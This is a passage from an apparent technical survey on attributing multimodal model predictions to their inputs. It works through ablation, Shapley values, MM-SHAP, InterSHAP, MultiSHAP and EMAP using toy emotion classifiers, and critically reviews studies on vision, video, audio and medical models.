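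Removing the picture reduced accuracy less on the new questions because they were harder and the models had less accuracy to lose, not because the questions needed the picture less. Phi-4 Multimodal, for example, scored only 10 percent on the questions written from the picture alone, and lost 7 of those 10 points without it.

The question format may explain why the original questions were so hard to answer without pictures, even though some came from AI2D and GQA, where other studies found that text was often enough. Accuracy was 5 to 9 percent, well below random guessing on multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the models had to write their own answers or declined to give one. If so, much of what looks like knowledge in the text-only results comes from the answer options. Singla and colleagues tested proprietary models only with the pictures, so the results don't show whether those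 models rely on pictures more than open models do.

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Without pictures, those models might do better than the ones tested because they have more background knowledge, or worse if they more often detect that a picture is missing.

### Does a model ignore a picture it can do without?

A model that keeps 75 percent of its accuracy without pictures may still use them for every question when it has them. Imagine two models that each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly with the pictures and 60 without. The first uses the picture only when the question doesn't suggest an answer, while the second always uses it. Suppose we edit the pictures for the 80 questions each model answered correctly, so that a different answer becomes right. The first model changes its answer in 20 cases and the second in all 80, even though removing the pictures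 reduces their accuracy equally.

On the input (1,1), removing the face doesn't change the output of EITHER, even though the angry face alone would have been enough to produce it. Asadi and colleagues write that if a system's outputs do not meaningfully shift when the image is removed, it is by definition not grounding its reasoning in the image. This is too strong as a rule for single predictions, though they also say they don't claim that models never use images.

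In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a model given an image was answering without using it. They ran two open models on the same questions with and without the image. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model responded without the image that it couldn't answer. They then trained probes to predict the label from the model's internal values during the run with the image. To prevent the probes from relying on the topic, they used pairs of responses, one with each label, to slightly different wordings of the same question about the same image.

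Linear probes were right 57 to 75 percent of the time on three benchmarks, where chance is 50 percent. Probes that used the difference between the two members of a pair reached 71 to 97 percent. So the models' internal values differ between the two kinds of response. But the labels can't show that the model ignored the image. A model that examines an X-ray and finds that it confirms what the question suggested will also give the same answer with and without the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their label a proxy and leave testing what causes the responses to future work.

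A better test would start with questions that the model answers correctly without the picture. It would pair each question with three pictures: the original, a version with one edit that changes the right answer, and a version with an equally large edit that doesn't. Running the original several times would show how often the answer changes by chance. If the answer changes to the new correct one after the first edit but stays the same after the second, the model uses the relevant detail, even though it could have guessed the original answer without the picture. If the answer stays the same when people can easily see that it should change, it doesn't depend on that detail.

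In the ostrich experiment, the model's answers mostly stayed the same when Zhou and colleagues edited a detail of the picture. This is much stronger evidence that the model answered from prior knowledge than a high score without pictures, although the edited detail still had some effect on the late layers. To show that a model ignores a picture in its computation as well as in its answer, a tester would have to repeat their swap of internal states and find no effect at any layer.

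## How can credit for one prediction be divided between modalities?

Removing a modality from the full input and adding it to an empty one can give different results. EITHER loses no points when the voice is removed from the full input, but gains 4 when the voice is added to an empty one. A Shapley value averages the two results into one number. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff fairly among several players. When researchers apply it to a model, the players are parts of the input and the payoff is usually the model's output.

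### The Shapley formula

Imagine that the players join a group one at a time. Each gets credit for how much the payoff changes when they join. This can depend on who is already there, so we average over all possible orders. For player i in a game with n players, the average is

credit of i = sum over groups S without i of (|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! × [payoff(S and i) − payoff(S)])

Here |S| is the number of players in S, and the factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two modalities, the formula reduces to

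credit of voice = ½ × [payoff(voice) − payoff(nothing)] + ½ × [payoff(both) − payoff(face)]

The first bracket is what the voice earns alone, and the second is what the score loses without it.

Shapley values are the only way of dividing credit that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the payoff for all players minus the payoff for none.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every group get the same credit.
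- Null player: a player that never changes the payoff gets zero.
- Linearity: if we add two payoffs together, each player's credit is the sum of the credits for the two.

We can now divide the score of 4 that all three toy classifiers give to an angry voice with an angry face. We use calm as the reference input, and the score is 0 when both voice and face are calm. In EITHER, an angry voice adds 4 to the score when the face is calm and 0 when the face is angry, so its credit is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. In BOTH, it adds 0 when the face is calm and 4 when the face is angry, so its credit is again 2. By symmetry, the face also gets 2 in each of these classifiers. In VOICE-ONLY, the voice gets 4 and the face gets 0.

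EITHER and BOTH receive identical credits even though they are opposite models. Ablation in both directions showed a difference between them, but averaging removes it. To preserve that difference, we would need a separate term for the joint effect of the two modalities.

### Choosing a reference input

Instead of using calm as the reference input, we could draw each absent modality at random and average the scores. Suppose we draw calm and angry equally often, whatever the other modality shows. EITHER scores 4 on three of the four possible inputs, so its payoff is 3 when both modalities are absent. Its payoff is 4 when one or both are present, which gives each modality ½ × (4 − 3) + ½ × (4 − 4) = 0.5. For BOTH, the payoff is 1 with neither modality, 2 with either one alone and 4 with both, so each modality gets 1.5. In VOICE-ONLY, the voice gets 2 and the face gets 0.

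The credits are smaller than before because they now explain the difference from an average score instead of from the score for a calm customer. EITHER usually returns 4, so that difference is small.

In a third version, we draw the absent modality to match the present one. Suppose half of all calls are angry and voice and face always agree. If the voice is angry, the face we draw is then always angry too. All three classifiers have a payoff of 2 with neither modality and 4 with voice, face or both, so each modality gets ½ × (4 − 2) + ½ × (4 − 4) = 1. The table shows the credit that voice and face get in each version.

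| Classifier | Calm reference | Drawn independently | Drawn to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| EITHER | 2 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| BOTH | 2 and 2 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1 and 1 |
| VOICE-ONLY | 4 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

VOICE-ONLY doesn't use the face, yet the face gets half the credit in the last column. We can infer from an angry face that the voice is angry too, so learning the face changes the payoff. The result is therefore consistent with the null player axiom.

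An input's credit for a prediction can also be negative. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses a small loan model in which the probability of approval is 90 percent for men with good credit, 18 percent for women with good credit, 4.5 percent for men with bad credit and zero for women with bad credit. If we draw absent inputs independently, with each value equally likely, the average probability is 28.1 percent. For a woman with good credit, the formula subtracts 27.6 points for gender and adds 17.4 for good credit, which gives 18 percent.

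### Explaining the model or the data

Researchers call the version with independent draws interventional or marginal, and the version with matching draws conditional or observational. The choice between them is often the most consequential one in a Shapley explanation, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for independent draws in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, because finding out what a model does without an input requires breaking the link between that input and the others. Matching draws preserve the link, so they give an input credit for being associated with something the model uses, as with the face in VOICE-ONLY.

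The main objection is that independent draws produce combinations that never occur. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland argued that this can give implausibly large credits to strongly correlated inputs. If voice and face always agree, the toy classifiers EITHER and BOTH differ only on mismatched calls, which never occur, yet the credits of 0.5 and 1.5 depend on those calls. A trained network's outputs for such inputs may be largely accidental.

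*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version, which accounts for the possibility that changing one input changes another. It requires knowing the causal relationships between the inputs. If shouting makes people frown, the voice gets some credit even in a classifier that uses only the face, but the face gets none in VOICE-ONLY, because frowning doesn't make people shout.

The dispute remains unsettled. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional version the most common. Both cite Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper introducing SHAP. This is possible because, as Janzing and colleagues explain, the theory behind the SHAP software used conditional averages, but parts of the software approximated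 them with independent draws.

Chen and colleagues compared these two methods on the health survey, where only the interventional one gave body mass index no credit. They are probably right that the choice should depend on the purpose, and the interventional version suits asking what a prediction relies on. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that the conditional version also requires an estimate of how the inputs depend on each other, which for a multimodal model could mean generating realistic voices to match a given face. Most multimodal studies use neither version and instead blank the absent parts, which amounts to using a fixed reference input like calm.

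### MM-SHAP

In MM-SHAP, the method that Parcalabescu and Frank proposed as an alternative to accuracy tests, the players are small pieces of the input: tokens of the text and rectangular patches of the picture. The method hides random groups of pieces, by replacing text tokens with a mask symbol and setting the pixels of patches to zero, and records the model's output each time. From these outputs it estimates a Shapley value for every piece. It then ignores the signs and adds up the values for each modality:

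text share = sum of |credit| over text pieces ÷ sum of |credit| over all pieces

The rest of the credit goes to the picture, so a text share of 50 percent means the two modalities are balanced. There are too many combinations of pieces to compute exact values, so Parcalabescu and Frank randomly sampled 2p + 1 combinations for p pieces, or 81 for 40 pieces.

The method was applied to three model designs from 2019 to 2021. CLIP encodes a picture and a caption separately, then compares the results. LXMERT and ALBEF mix the modalities in shared layers. The table shows the average text share, in percent. The first two columns are for correct captions. VALSE is a benchmark that tests whether models can tell correct captions from ones with a small error. The ranges cover four versions of ALBEF trained for different tasks.

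| Model | Matching everyday captions | Matching captions in VALSE | Answering questions (VQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.3 | 50.7 | not tested |
| LXMERT | 35.5 | 41.9 | 51.5 |
| ALBEF | 56.6 to 64.1 | 56.0 to 62.4 | 66.7 |

The models did not all favour the same modality. The shares also varied between examples, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. Replacing the everyday captions with random ones raised LXMERT's text share from 35.5 to 62.8 percent.

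Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that LXMERT relies more on the picture than on the text, siding with Frank and colleagues against Gat and colleagues. But their evidence comes from matching captions to pictures, while Gat and colleagues tested question answering. For question answering, their MM-SHAP measure gives LXMERT a text share of 51.5 percent on one benchmark and 57.8 percent on another, which hardly contradicts Gat and colleagues.

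CLIP's balance may partly reflect how its score is computed, as a product of a picture vector and a text vector. If hiding either factor reduces a product to zero, the two factors always get equal credit, as in BOTH. CLIP doesn't fit this case exactly, because hiding a picture doesn't reduce its score to exactly zero.

MM-SHAP measures something other than accuracy, as intended. LXMERT ranked the correct caption above the altered one 69.2 percent of the time in a test of counting small numbers, but only 42.6 percent of the time in another test where the correct numbers were above 4 and the altered ones between 0 and 3. Its MM-SHAP text share barely changed, from 47.3 to 46.4 percent. The model was apparently biased toward captions with small numbers, which the text share did not reflect.

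### Signs and masks

Suppose a model of anger adds 2 points for a raised voice and 3 for lowered eyebrows, and subtracts 3 for a smile. A customer shows all three signs, so the score is 2. If eyebrows and mouth are separate pieces, MM-SHAP gives the face (3 + 3) ÷ (2 + 3 + 3), or 75 percent. If the whole face is one piece, its effects cancel out and its share is zero.

Both answers describe the same calculation. The first shows that the model used the face, even though the second shows that the face did not change the final score. MM-SHAP ignores the signs of the credits when it turns them into percentages, so the credits no longer add up to the output and the method does not satisfy the efficiency axiom.

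Ignoring signs also makes sampling errors more harmful. If a piece has a true credit of zero because it raises the output in some groups and lowers it in others, a small sample will usually give it a positive or negative credit, and taking the absolute value makes either one positive. Averaging over more examples doesn't remove this extra credit. Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that sampling errors average out over a dataset applies to signed credits, which are too high for some examples and too low for others.

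Even in an additive model, the shares can depend on the reference values used to mask a modality. For example, a model might add 2 points for an angry voice and 2 for an angry face, and a customer might have both. If the reference is calm, voice and face each get 50 percent of the credit. If the reference is the average over all customers, of whom 10 percent have an angry voice and 50 percent an angry face, the voice gets 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 points and the face gets 2 × 0.5 = 1. The voice's share rises to 64 percent because an angry voice is rarer than an angry face.

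Real inputs often have no obvious neutral reference. A black patch can look like a dark object, and silence can be part of the music. In medical records, a blank may mean that nobody ordered the test, which can be informative. Other options include an average, noise or a realistic input that would have changed the prediction.

### How finely to cut the input

The eyebrows and the smile show that the result can depend on how we divide a modality into pieces. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, examine this with six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. Their players are whole video frames and whole words, and they treat video, question and answer options as three modalities. They report two scores. The total share is calculated as in MM-SHAP. The per-piece share first divides each modality's sum by its number of pieces:

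per-piece share of video = mean |credit| of a frame ÷ sum of the three modalities' mean |credits|

The table shows, in percent, the video's shares of the credit and the models' accuracy on 50 questions from EgoSchema, a set of videos filmed from the camera wearer's point of view.

| Model | Frames | Total share of video | Per-piece share of video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 9 | 31 | 20 |
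| InternVideo | 10 | 20 | 51 | 36 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 11 | 30 | 56 |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 15 | 16 | 72 |
| LongVA | 128 | 12 | 7 | 48 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | up to 180 | 30 | 14 | 70 |

VideoLLaMA3 ranks first among the models in its use of video when measured by total share, but fifth when measured by per-piece share. Most of the video shares are below one third, so Pollard and Wray conclude that the models under-use video.

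That conclusion doesn't follow from the shares alone. Video, question and answers need not each get a third. The per-piece share also tends to fall when a model receives more frames. If ten frames show the same thing and any one of them is enough, each frame gets a tenth of the credit by symmetry, even though the video as a whole matters just as much as it would with one frame. The total share can instead overstate a modality's importance, because many small credits can add up to a large sum.

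In an ablation on the same questions, blanking the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's accuracy by 26 points, while blanking the question lowered it by only 6. The per-piece share, however, was 14 percent for the video and 40 percent for the question. A typical question word affected the output more than a typical frame did, but the model's accuracy depended much more on the video as a whole than on the question.

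Researchers have tried several ways to make the pieces comparable. Parcalabescu and Frank use smaller image patches when the text is longer, so that both modalities have a similar number of pieces. *mllm-shap* (Muszyński, Pozorski and Ganzha, 2026) groups audio tokens by speech sound, which also cuts the number of combinations by a factor of 10 to 50.

Methods that don't use Shapley values face the same problem. In *What are You Looking at?*, Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025) hide one piece of a medical image or record at a time and add up the changes in the output. They warn that if the pieces are as small as single pixels, the output hardly changes and the method underestimates the image's contribution, but they find that larger patches give similar results to each other. Among networks trained on the same chest X-rays and reports, the image's share ranged from 2 to 59 percent. Hiding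 one piece at a time also misses redundant evidence, just as removing either modality alone from EITHER has no effect.

If we only want to divide credit between modalities, we can avoid the problem by treating each whole modality as one player. This takes so few runs of the model that we can compute exact values with their signs. But we no longer learn which parts of a modality mattered, and hiding a whole modality changes the input more drastically than hiding a few pieces.

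### Speech and music

Recent studies have applied the method to models that process audio. Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, examined six systems that recognise speech from sound and lip movements. The payoff was the log-probability of each word or part of a word in the system's own transcript. Whisper-Flamingo's audio encoder produces 50 features per second and its video encoder produces 25, so they hid its audio features in pairs, each covering the same length of time as one video feature.

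On clean recordings of TED talks, sound's share of the credit was 63 to 73 percent for most systems. At −10 decibels, where the noise has ten times the energy of the speech, it fell to between 39 and 46 percent. Auto-AVSR, the exception, stayed at about 57 percent whatever the noise. Cappellazzo and colleagues expected the systems to rely almost entirely on the lips in such noise, and interpret sound's remaining share as a bias towards sound.

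The shares can't show whether the sound helped or harmed the prediction, because noise that pushes a system towards the wrong word counts as much as speech that pushes it towards the right one. A high audio share might therefore mean that noise is misleading the system, or that the system can still extract useful speech.

Ablation again gives a more extreme result than the shares. On clean recordings, removing the video hardly changed the error rate, while removing the sound multiplied it by ten or more for most systems. If the players had been whole modalities, the sound would probably have received nearly all the credit. The video's share of about a third must come largely from cases where parts of the sound were hidden and the lip movements could supply the missing information, and from summing the absolute values of small credits.

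The shares also depend on the data. At −10 decibels, Whisper-Flamingo's audio share was 40 percent on the TED talks but 88 percent on BBC programmes. Cappellazzo and colleagues suggest that the shares differ because the model's video encoder was trained on the talks. This fits poorly with their broader conclusion that the balance is intrinsic to each system's architecture.

*Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (Morais and Fuentes, 2025) applied MM-SHAP to two language models that answer multiple-choice questions about music. Qwen-Audio was right 44 percent of the time with an audio share of 23 percent. MU-LLaMA was right 30 percent of the time, although it used sound and text equally by this measure. So a model that uses both modalities equally is not necessarily more accurate, at least on a benchmark where text-only models do about as well.

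Qwen-Audio did not ignore the sound, even though audio received a low share of the credit. When it answered that a piece contained a bell, the moments that most increased the probability of the word "bell" included the one where the bell rang. In MU-LLaMA, negative credits were as strong as positive ones, so part of its balanced score came from sounds that made its answer less likely.

When Morais and Fuentes asked Qwen-Audio to describe the music instead, its average audio share rose to 73 percent. They attribute this to the task. But they used the same number of audio pieces as for the multiple-choice questions, while the text was presumably much shorter without answer options and a worked example. Having fewer text pieces to receive credit could also have raised the audio share. They could have separated the two explanations by repeating the test with all the audio as one player and all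 the text as another.

### Accuracy as the payoff

The payoff can also be accuracy, which shows how much a modality helps a model answer correctly. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tested ten models on questions that came with a video, a sound recording and a text about the same subject, such as a barking dog. People could identify the subject from each modality in 93 to 95 percent of cases. The benchmark replaces every combination of the three with material about other subjects, so a modality counts as absent when it contradicts the others.

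Text received the most credit in all ten models. Replacing inputs with mismatched ones supports this result. Mismatched text lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 points, mismatched video by 6.1 points and mismatched sound by almost nothing.

Audio received negative credit in seven models, and Al Nazi and colleagues conclude that it is "actively detrimental" in most of them. This result comes mainly from one comparison. In one test setting, average accuracy was 36.4 percent with only audio intact and 52.6 percent with no modality intact. With three modalities, this comparison has a weight of one third, so it lowers audio's average credit by 5.4 points.

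However, the two accuracies measure different abilities. The right response is nearly always to decline to answer when nothing is intact, and nearly always to name the fact in question when the sound is intact. If a model is good at declining, its modalities therefore receive less credit. Gemini 2.0 scored 89.8 percent with everything intact and 81.8 percent with nothing intact, so by the efficiency axiom the credits of its three modalities add up to only 8 points. VideoLLaMA2 rarely declined, and its credits add up to 75 points. If we instead gave the empty group the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options, the same comparison would add 5.5 points to the sound's credit.

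The right payoff can be either accuracy or the model's output, depending on the question. A developer deciding whether a microphone is worth its cost needs to measure accuracy, but explaining why a model called a particular customer angry requires the output.

### Intervals for Shapley scores

A third kind of payoff avoids masks altogether. Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, train a separate model for every combination of modalities and measure how much each combination reduces the error:

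payoff(S) = error of a guess that uses no modality − error of a model trained on S

The credits measure how useful each modality is to a learning method, not how one trained network uses it. They can also differ greatly between people, so Chandy and colleagues calculate a range for each person.

One method, a form of conformal inference, estimates a range for the credit each modality will get for a new person. The credit itself can't be computed in advance because it depends on an outcome nobody knows yet. The method divides the data into two halves and trains the models on the first. It then computes the credit of every modality for each person in the second half, whose outcomes are known, and fits two curves that predict a low and a high percentile of the credit from a person's characteristics. For a new person, the curves give an interval that should contain the credit at a chosen rate.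 Conformal inference sets the width of the intervals from held-out data, without assuming a particular probability distribution. The intervals apply to the credits from one set of trained models, and training on other people could give different credits.

Chandy and colleagues predicted the cognitive scores of 557 people in an Alzheimer's study from measurements of two proteins, amyloid and tau, and from brain scans of cortical thickness. They tested whether each modality's average estimated credit was above zero in various groups. Among women, it was significantly above zero for tau (p = 0.014) and the scans (p = 0.0002), but among men both p-values were 1.00.

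Chandy and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how the disease progresses in women and men. But the test is one-sided, so a p-value of 1.00 means that the average estimated credit was clearly below zero. In men, adding tau or the scans apparently made the predictions worse, which could easily happen with models trained on about 175 people. The test also treats values from one fitted curve as independent measurements, which leaves out the uncertainty in the curve. This makes the p-values more extreme than the data justify, including one reported as exactly zero for amyloid in people with Alzheimer's disease.

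## How can joint effects be separated from the effects of each modality?

Shapley values give voice and face 2 points each in both EITHER and BOTH, although one classifier needs a single angry sign and the other needs two. To tell them apart, we can calculate the interaction, the part of a score that the separate effects of voice and face don't account for:

interaction = v(both) − v(voice) − v(face) + v(none)

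Here v is the model's score when only the modalities in brackets are present. With calm as the reference input, when a customer's voice and face are both angry, the interaction is 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4 for EITHER, 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4 for BOTH, and 4 − 4 − 0 + 0 = 0 for VOICE-ONLY.

We can now write the score of 4 as a sum of a voice effect, a face effect and an interaction. For EITHER the sum is 4 + 4 − 4, and for BOTH it is 0 + 0 + 4. The Shapley formula gives each modality half of the interaction, so both sums become 2 + 2.

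An additive model has an interaction of zero on every input. A negative interaction means that the two modalities together add less than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction can be negative even when the modalities agree, as in EITHER, where the second angry sign adds nothing once the first is present.

The result again depends on what replaces an absent modality. The table shows the interaction between an angry voice and an angry face under the three choices used for Shapley values, when calm and angry are equally common.

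| Absent modality | EITHER | BOTH | VOICE-ONLY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to calm | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Drawn independently | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Drawn to match the other | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Matching draws produce an interaction even in VOICE-ONLY, which doesn't use the face, so they can't be used to find out how a model combines its inputs. With a fixed calm face as the reference, the interaction is always zero when the face is already calm, because replacing it changes nothing. BOTH therefore shows no interaction for an angry voice with a calm face, although an angry face would have raised the score to 4. Independent draws give an interaction of −1 in this case.

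### InterSHAP

Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, turned the interaction into a percentage called InterSHAP. For two modalities and one example, it is

InterSHAP = |interaction| ÷ (|voice effect| + |face effect| + |interaction|)

With calm as the reference, an angry voice and face give an interaction share of 100 percent for BOTH, 33 percent for EITHER and 0 percent for VOICE-ONLY. With three or more modalities, the method averages each pair's interaction over the possible combinations of the others. Because the formula drops the signs, a share of 33 percent could come from modalities that partly replace each other or partly depend on each other.

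The InterSHAP figure for a whole dataset depends on whether we drop the signs of the effects before or after averaging them. Chen and colleagues, whose *MSCR* training method rewards predictions that beat an average of single-modality ones, average first. Suppose half of all calls are calm in both voice and face, the other half are angry in both, and we draw absent modalities independently. In BOTH, the voice and face effects are each −1 in calm calls and 1 in angry ones, while the interaction is 1 in all calls. If we average first, the voice and face effects cancel out and InterSHAP is 100 percent, but if we drop the signs first, it is 33 percent. Published figures are comparable only if they were calculated in the same order.

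In three audio-video tasks, the training method that *MSCR* builds on produced InterSHAP scores of 4.7 to 12.1 percent. *MSCR* raised these to between 9.2 and 18.2 percent, while accuracy rose by only 1.3 to 1.9 points. *InfMasking* (2026), another training method meant to promote joint effects, raised the score from 0.25 to 8.91 percent on one benchmark and from 3.81 to 6.73 percent on another. How much a network combines its modalities therefore depends partly on training, but the scores remained modest even with methods designed to increase them.

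Chen and colleagues support their result with a second test, which measures how often the network is right when the separate predictions from each modality are both wrong. On the same three tasks, this rate rose from between 6 and 10 percent to between 10 and 15 percent. However, an additive model can also pass this test. Suppose a speaker is sad, and a voice model scores angry, sad and calm at 5, 4 and 0, while a face model scores them at 0, 4 and 5. The voice model alone predicts angry and the face model alone predicts calm. Adding the scores gives 5, 8 and 5, so the combined prediction is sad, without any interaction between the modalities.

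### Joint effects in predicting cancer survival

Doctors might expect the meaning of a tumour's appearance to depend on which genes are active. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, tested whether networks learn this kind of dependence. They used microscope images of tissue and measurements of gene activity from 575 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. Each network produced a log-risk score, which is higher for patients predicted to die sooner.

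Suppose the image alone raises the model's score by 0.4, gene activity alone raises it by 0.6, and both together raise it by 1.05. The interaction is 0.05, or 4.8 percent of the total. Swift and colleagues use these numbers in an example but get 2.4 percent, because they halve the interaction and then compare it with Shapley values, which already include it. They also round one of those values from 0.625 down to 0.6. Their printed formula would give a pure interaction a share of only 33 percent, but their test on artificial data with a pure interaction gave 99.7 percent. The software probably used the correct split, then, and the error is only in the explanation.

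They compared four ways of fusing the same image and gene features. The C-index in the table is the probability that a model correctly ranks the risk of two randomly chosen patients, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Fusion method | C-index | InterSHAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Joined features, then ordinary hidden layers | 0.636 | 4.82 |
| Attention between modalities | 0.814 | 3.03 |
| Multiplied features | 0.819 | 3.72 |
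| Learned weights for each modality | 0.807 | 4.45 |

In all four, the image accounted for 37 to 44 percent of the total effect, gene activity for 52 to 60 percent, and their interaction for less than 5 percent. Swift and colleagues conclude that the better networks gained accuracy by adding complementary signals from the image and gene activity rather than by learning interactions between them.

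The finding of low interaction is more convincing than their further claim that better models show less interaction between modalities. That claim is based on four networks, and most of the difference in InterSHAP comes from the weakest one. When they trained that network ten more times on different splits of the data, its InterSHAP averaged 1.05 percent, which would be the lowest in the table instead of the highest.

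A network that multiplies its features can show an interaction of only 3.7 percent because multiplication is almost additive over a narrow range. If two factors both rise from 10 to 11, their product rises from 100 to 121. Each factor alone adds 10, and the interaction adds only 1, or 4.8 percent of the rise. A low InterSHAP therefore means that a model behaved almost additively on these patients, but it might not do so on patients further from the average.

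The percentages also depend on the masking method and the scale of the output. Swift and colleagues replaced absent features with their average. For the network with attention, using another patient's features instead changed the interaction from 3.03 to 3.51 percent, but setting the features to zero raised it to 12.13 percent, probably because the network had never seen such inputs. They measured effects on the log-risk because exponentiating it to get the risk creates interactions. For example, if the image adds 0.4 to the log-risk and the genes add 0.6, their interaction is zero on that scale but makes up 24 percent of their combined effect on the risk.

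### Pairs of words and image patches

InterSHAP doesn't show which word interacts with which part of a picture. Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, calculate an interaction for every pair of an image patch and a text token. For patch p and token t, they add them to a group S of other pieces:

joint effect = v(S, p and t) − v(S and p) − v(S and t) + v(S)

They average this over many random groups, masking absent pieces as MM-SHAP does. The synergy ratio is the sum of the positive values divided by the sum of all absolute values.

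When a model correctly answered "no" to "Are both dogs white?", the patches showing the brown dog had positive interactions with the question and those showing the white dog had negative ones, which makes sense because only the brown dog is evidence for "no". In another case, a model wrongly said that the white top of a bottle was orange, and the strongest positive interactions were with colourful objects elsewhere in the fridge. Maps of these interactions can suggest where an error came from, but we can't tell from a few selected examples how reliably they do so.

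The ratio is harder to interpret. It averaged 0.52 for both question-answering datasets, and 0.54 and 0.56 for two datasets of captioned photographs. Each map contains hundreds of estimated pairs, and random errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative would alone give a ratio of about 0.5. The ratio was also high for some wrong answers, such as the one in the bottle example (0.62), while it was 0.41 for the correct answer about the dogs.

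Despite its name, the published algorithm may not calculate Shapley interactions, because it picks groups uniformly at random and so gives every group the same weight. Game theorists call the resulting average a Banzhaf interaction. The Shapley version gives every group size the same total weight, so each very small or very large group counts for more. With 60 pieces, a uniformly chosen group nearly always contains between 20 and 40, so the algorithm hardly ever tests a nearly complete picture. Wang and Wang also mention sampling by group size, which could correct this. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, deliberately use a weighted Banzhaf version for models that compare pictures with text.

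The method is slow. With 128 random groups, one example took 70 seconds on a laptop, using a small model. It also covers only pairs, so it can miss an effect that needs two words and a patch together.

### EMAP: removing the interaction from a model

None of these measures shows whether interactions make a model more accurate. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, tested this by removing the interactions from a trained model's scores and checking how many answers were still right. Their method, empirical multimodally-additive projection or EMAP, runs the model on every text in a test set paired with every image. For N examples this takes N² runs. The new score for each original pair is

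EMAP score = average for this text over all images + average for this image over all texts − average over all N² pairs

The last term is needed because both averages include the model's overall average, which would otherwise count twice. The result is the additive model with the smallest total squared difference from the original model over all N² pairs.

For the toy classifiers, we average over the four combinations of voice and face. In EITHER, an angry voice has an average score of 4, as does an angry face, and the overall average is 3. The EMAP score for an angry voice and an angry face together is therefore 4 + 4 − 3 = 5. In BOTH, it is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Subtracting the EMAP score from the true score, which is 4 for both classifiers, gives the interaction when voice and face are drawn independently: −1 in EITHER and 1 in BOTH.

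| Voice | Face | EITHER | EITHER after EMAP | BOTH | BOTH after EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

If a score above 2 counts as a prediction of anger, EMAP changes every score but no prediction. A model can therefore have strong interactions and lose no accuracy when EMAP removes them. Hessel and Lee note that additive scores can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no rules for two yes-or-no inputs. The exceptions are XOR, which is "yes" only if the inputs differ, and its opposite. After EMAP, an XOR classifier gives the same score to every input.

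Hessel and Lee tested more complicated rules. They randomly generated over five million rules for three yes-or-no features per modality, and additive scores could not reproduce any of them exactly.

### What EMAP found

Hessel and Lee first checked EMAP on tasks where the modalities clearly had to interact. On artificial data where the answer depended on a product of two inputs, applying EMAP lowered a neural network's accuracy from 99.0 to 53.8 percent, close to chance. They then tested LXMERT on two benchmarks whose designers had tried to make both the picture and the question necessary. Its accuracy fell from 70.3 to 40.5 percent on VQA2 and from 60.3 to 41.0 percent on GQA. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.4 percent on VQA2 and 18.1 percent on GQA.

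The results were very different on seven tasks that used posts from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit. The tasks included predicting a post's purpose, its popularity and the feeling it expressed. On six of them, removing the interactions from the best model made almost no difference to its score. On the seventh, predicting how a tweet's text and picture relate, removing them lowered the score from 53.4 to 51.0.

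One of the sentiment tasks shows why comparing models isn't enough. A linear model had an accuracy of 76.1 percent, and a model that could combine picture and text reached 80.9 percent. With the interactions between picture and text removed, the second model still scored 80.7 percent, so nearly all of the gain came from something other than combining the modalities, probably from combinations of features within the text or within the picture.

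These results concern particular models from 2020 and don't show that the tasks can be solved without combining text and picture. Hessel and Lee suggest that the models may have had too few examples to learn interactions, or may have processed each modality too poorly to find useful ones. People might do better on these tasks by combining the two. A small loss in performance also doesn't show that a model ignored one modality, since an additive model can use both.

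LXMERT's 30-point loss under EMAP shows that it used interactions to answer VQA2 questions, but the loss may overstate how many of those questions require interactions. EMAP finds the additive model closest to the original over all pairs, most of which are mismatched, so another additive model might do better on the real pairs. Hessel and Lee mention text-only models that scored 44.3 percent on VQA2, more than LXMERT's 40.5 percent after EMAP, although on a different set of questions.

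EMAP averages a model's scores, so it can be applied to LXMERT, which scores a fixed list of about 3,100 answers. A model that generates free-form answers would first need a fixed set of answers to score. The number of runs also grows with the square of the number of examples, so 500 examples require 250,000 runs.

### Dividing up the information

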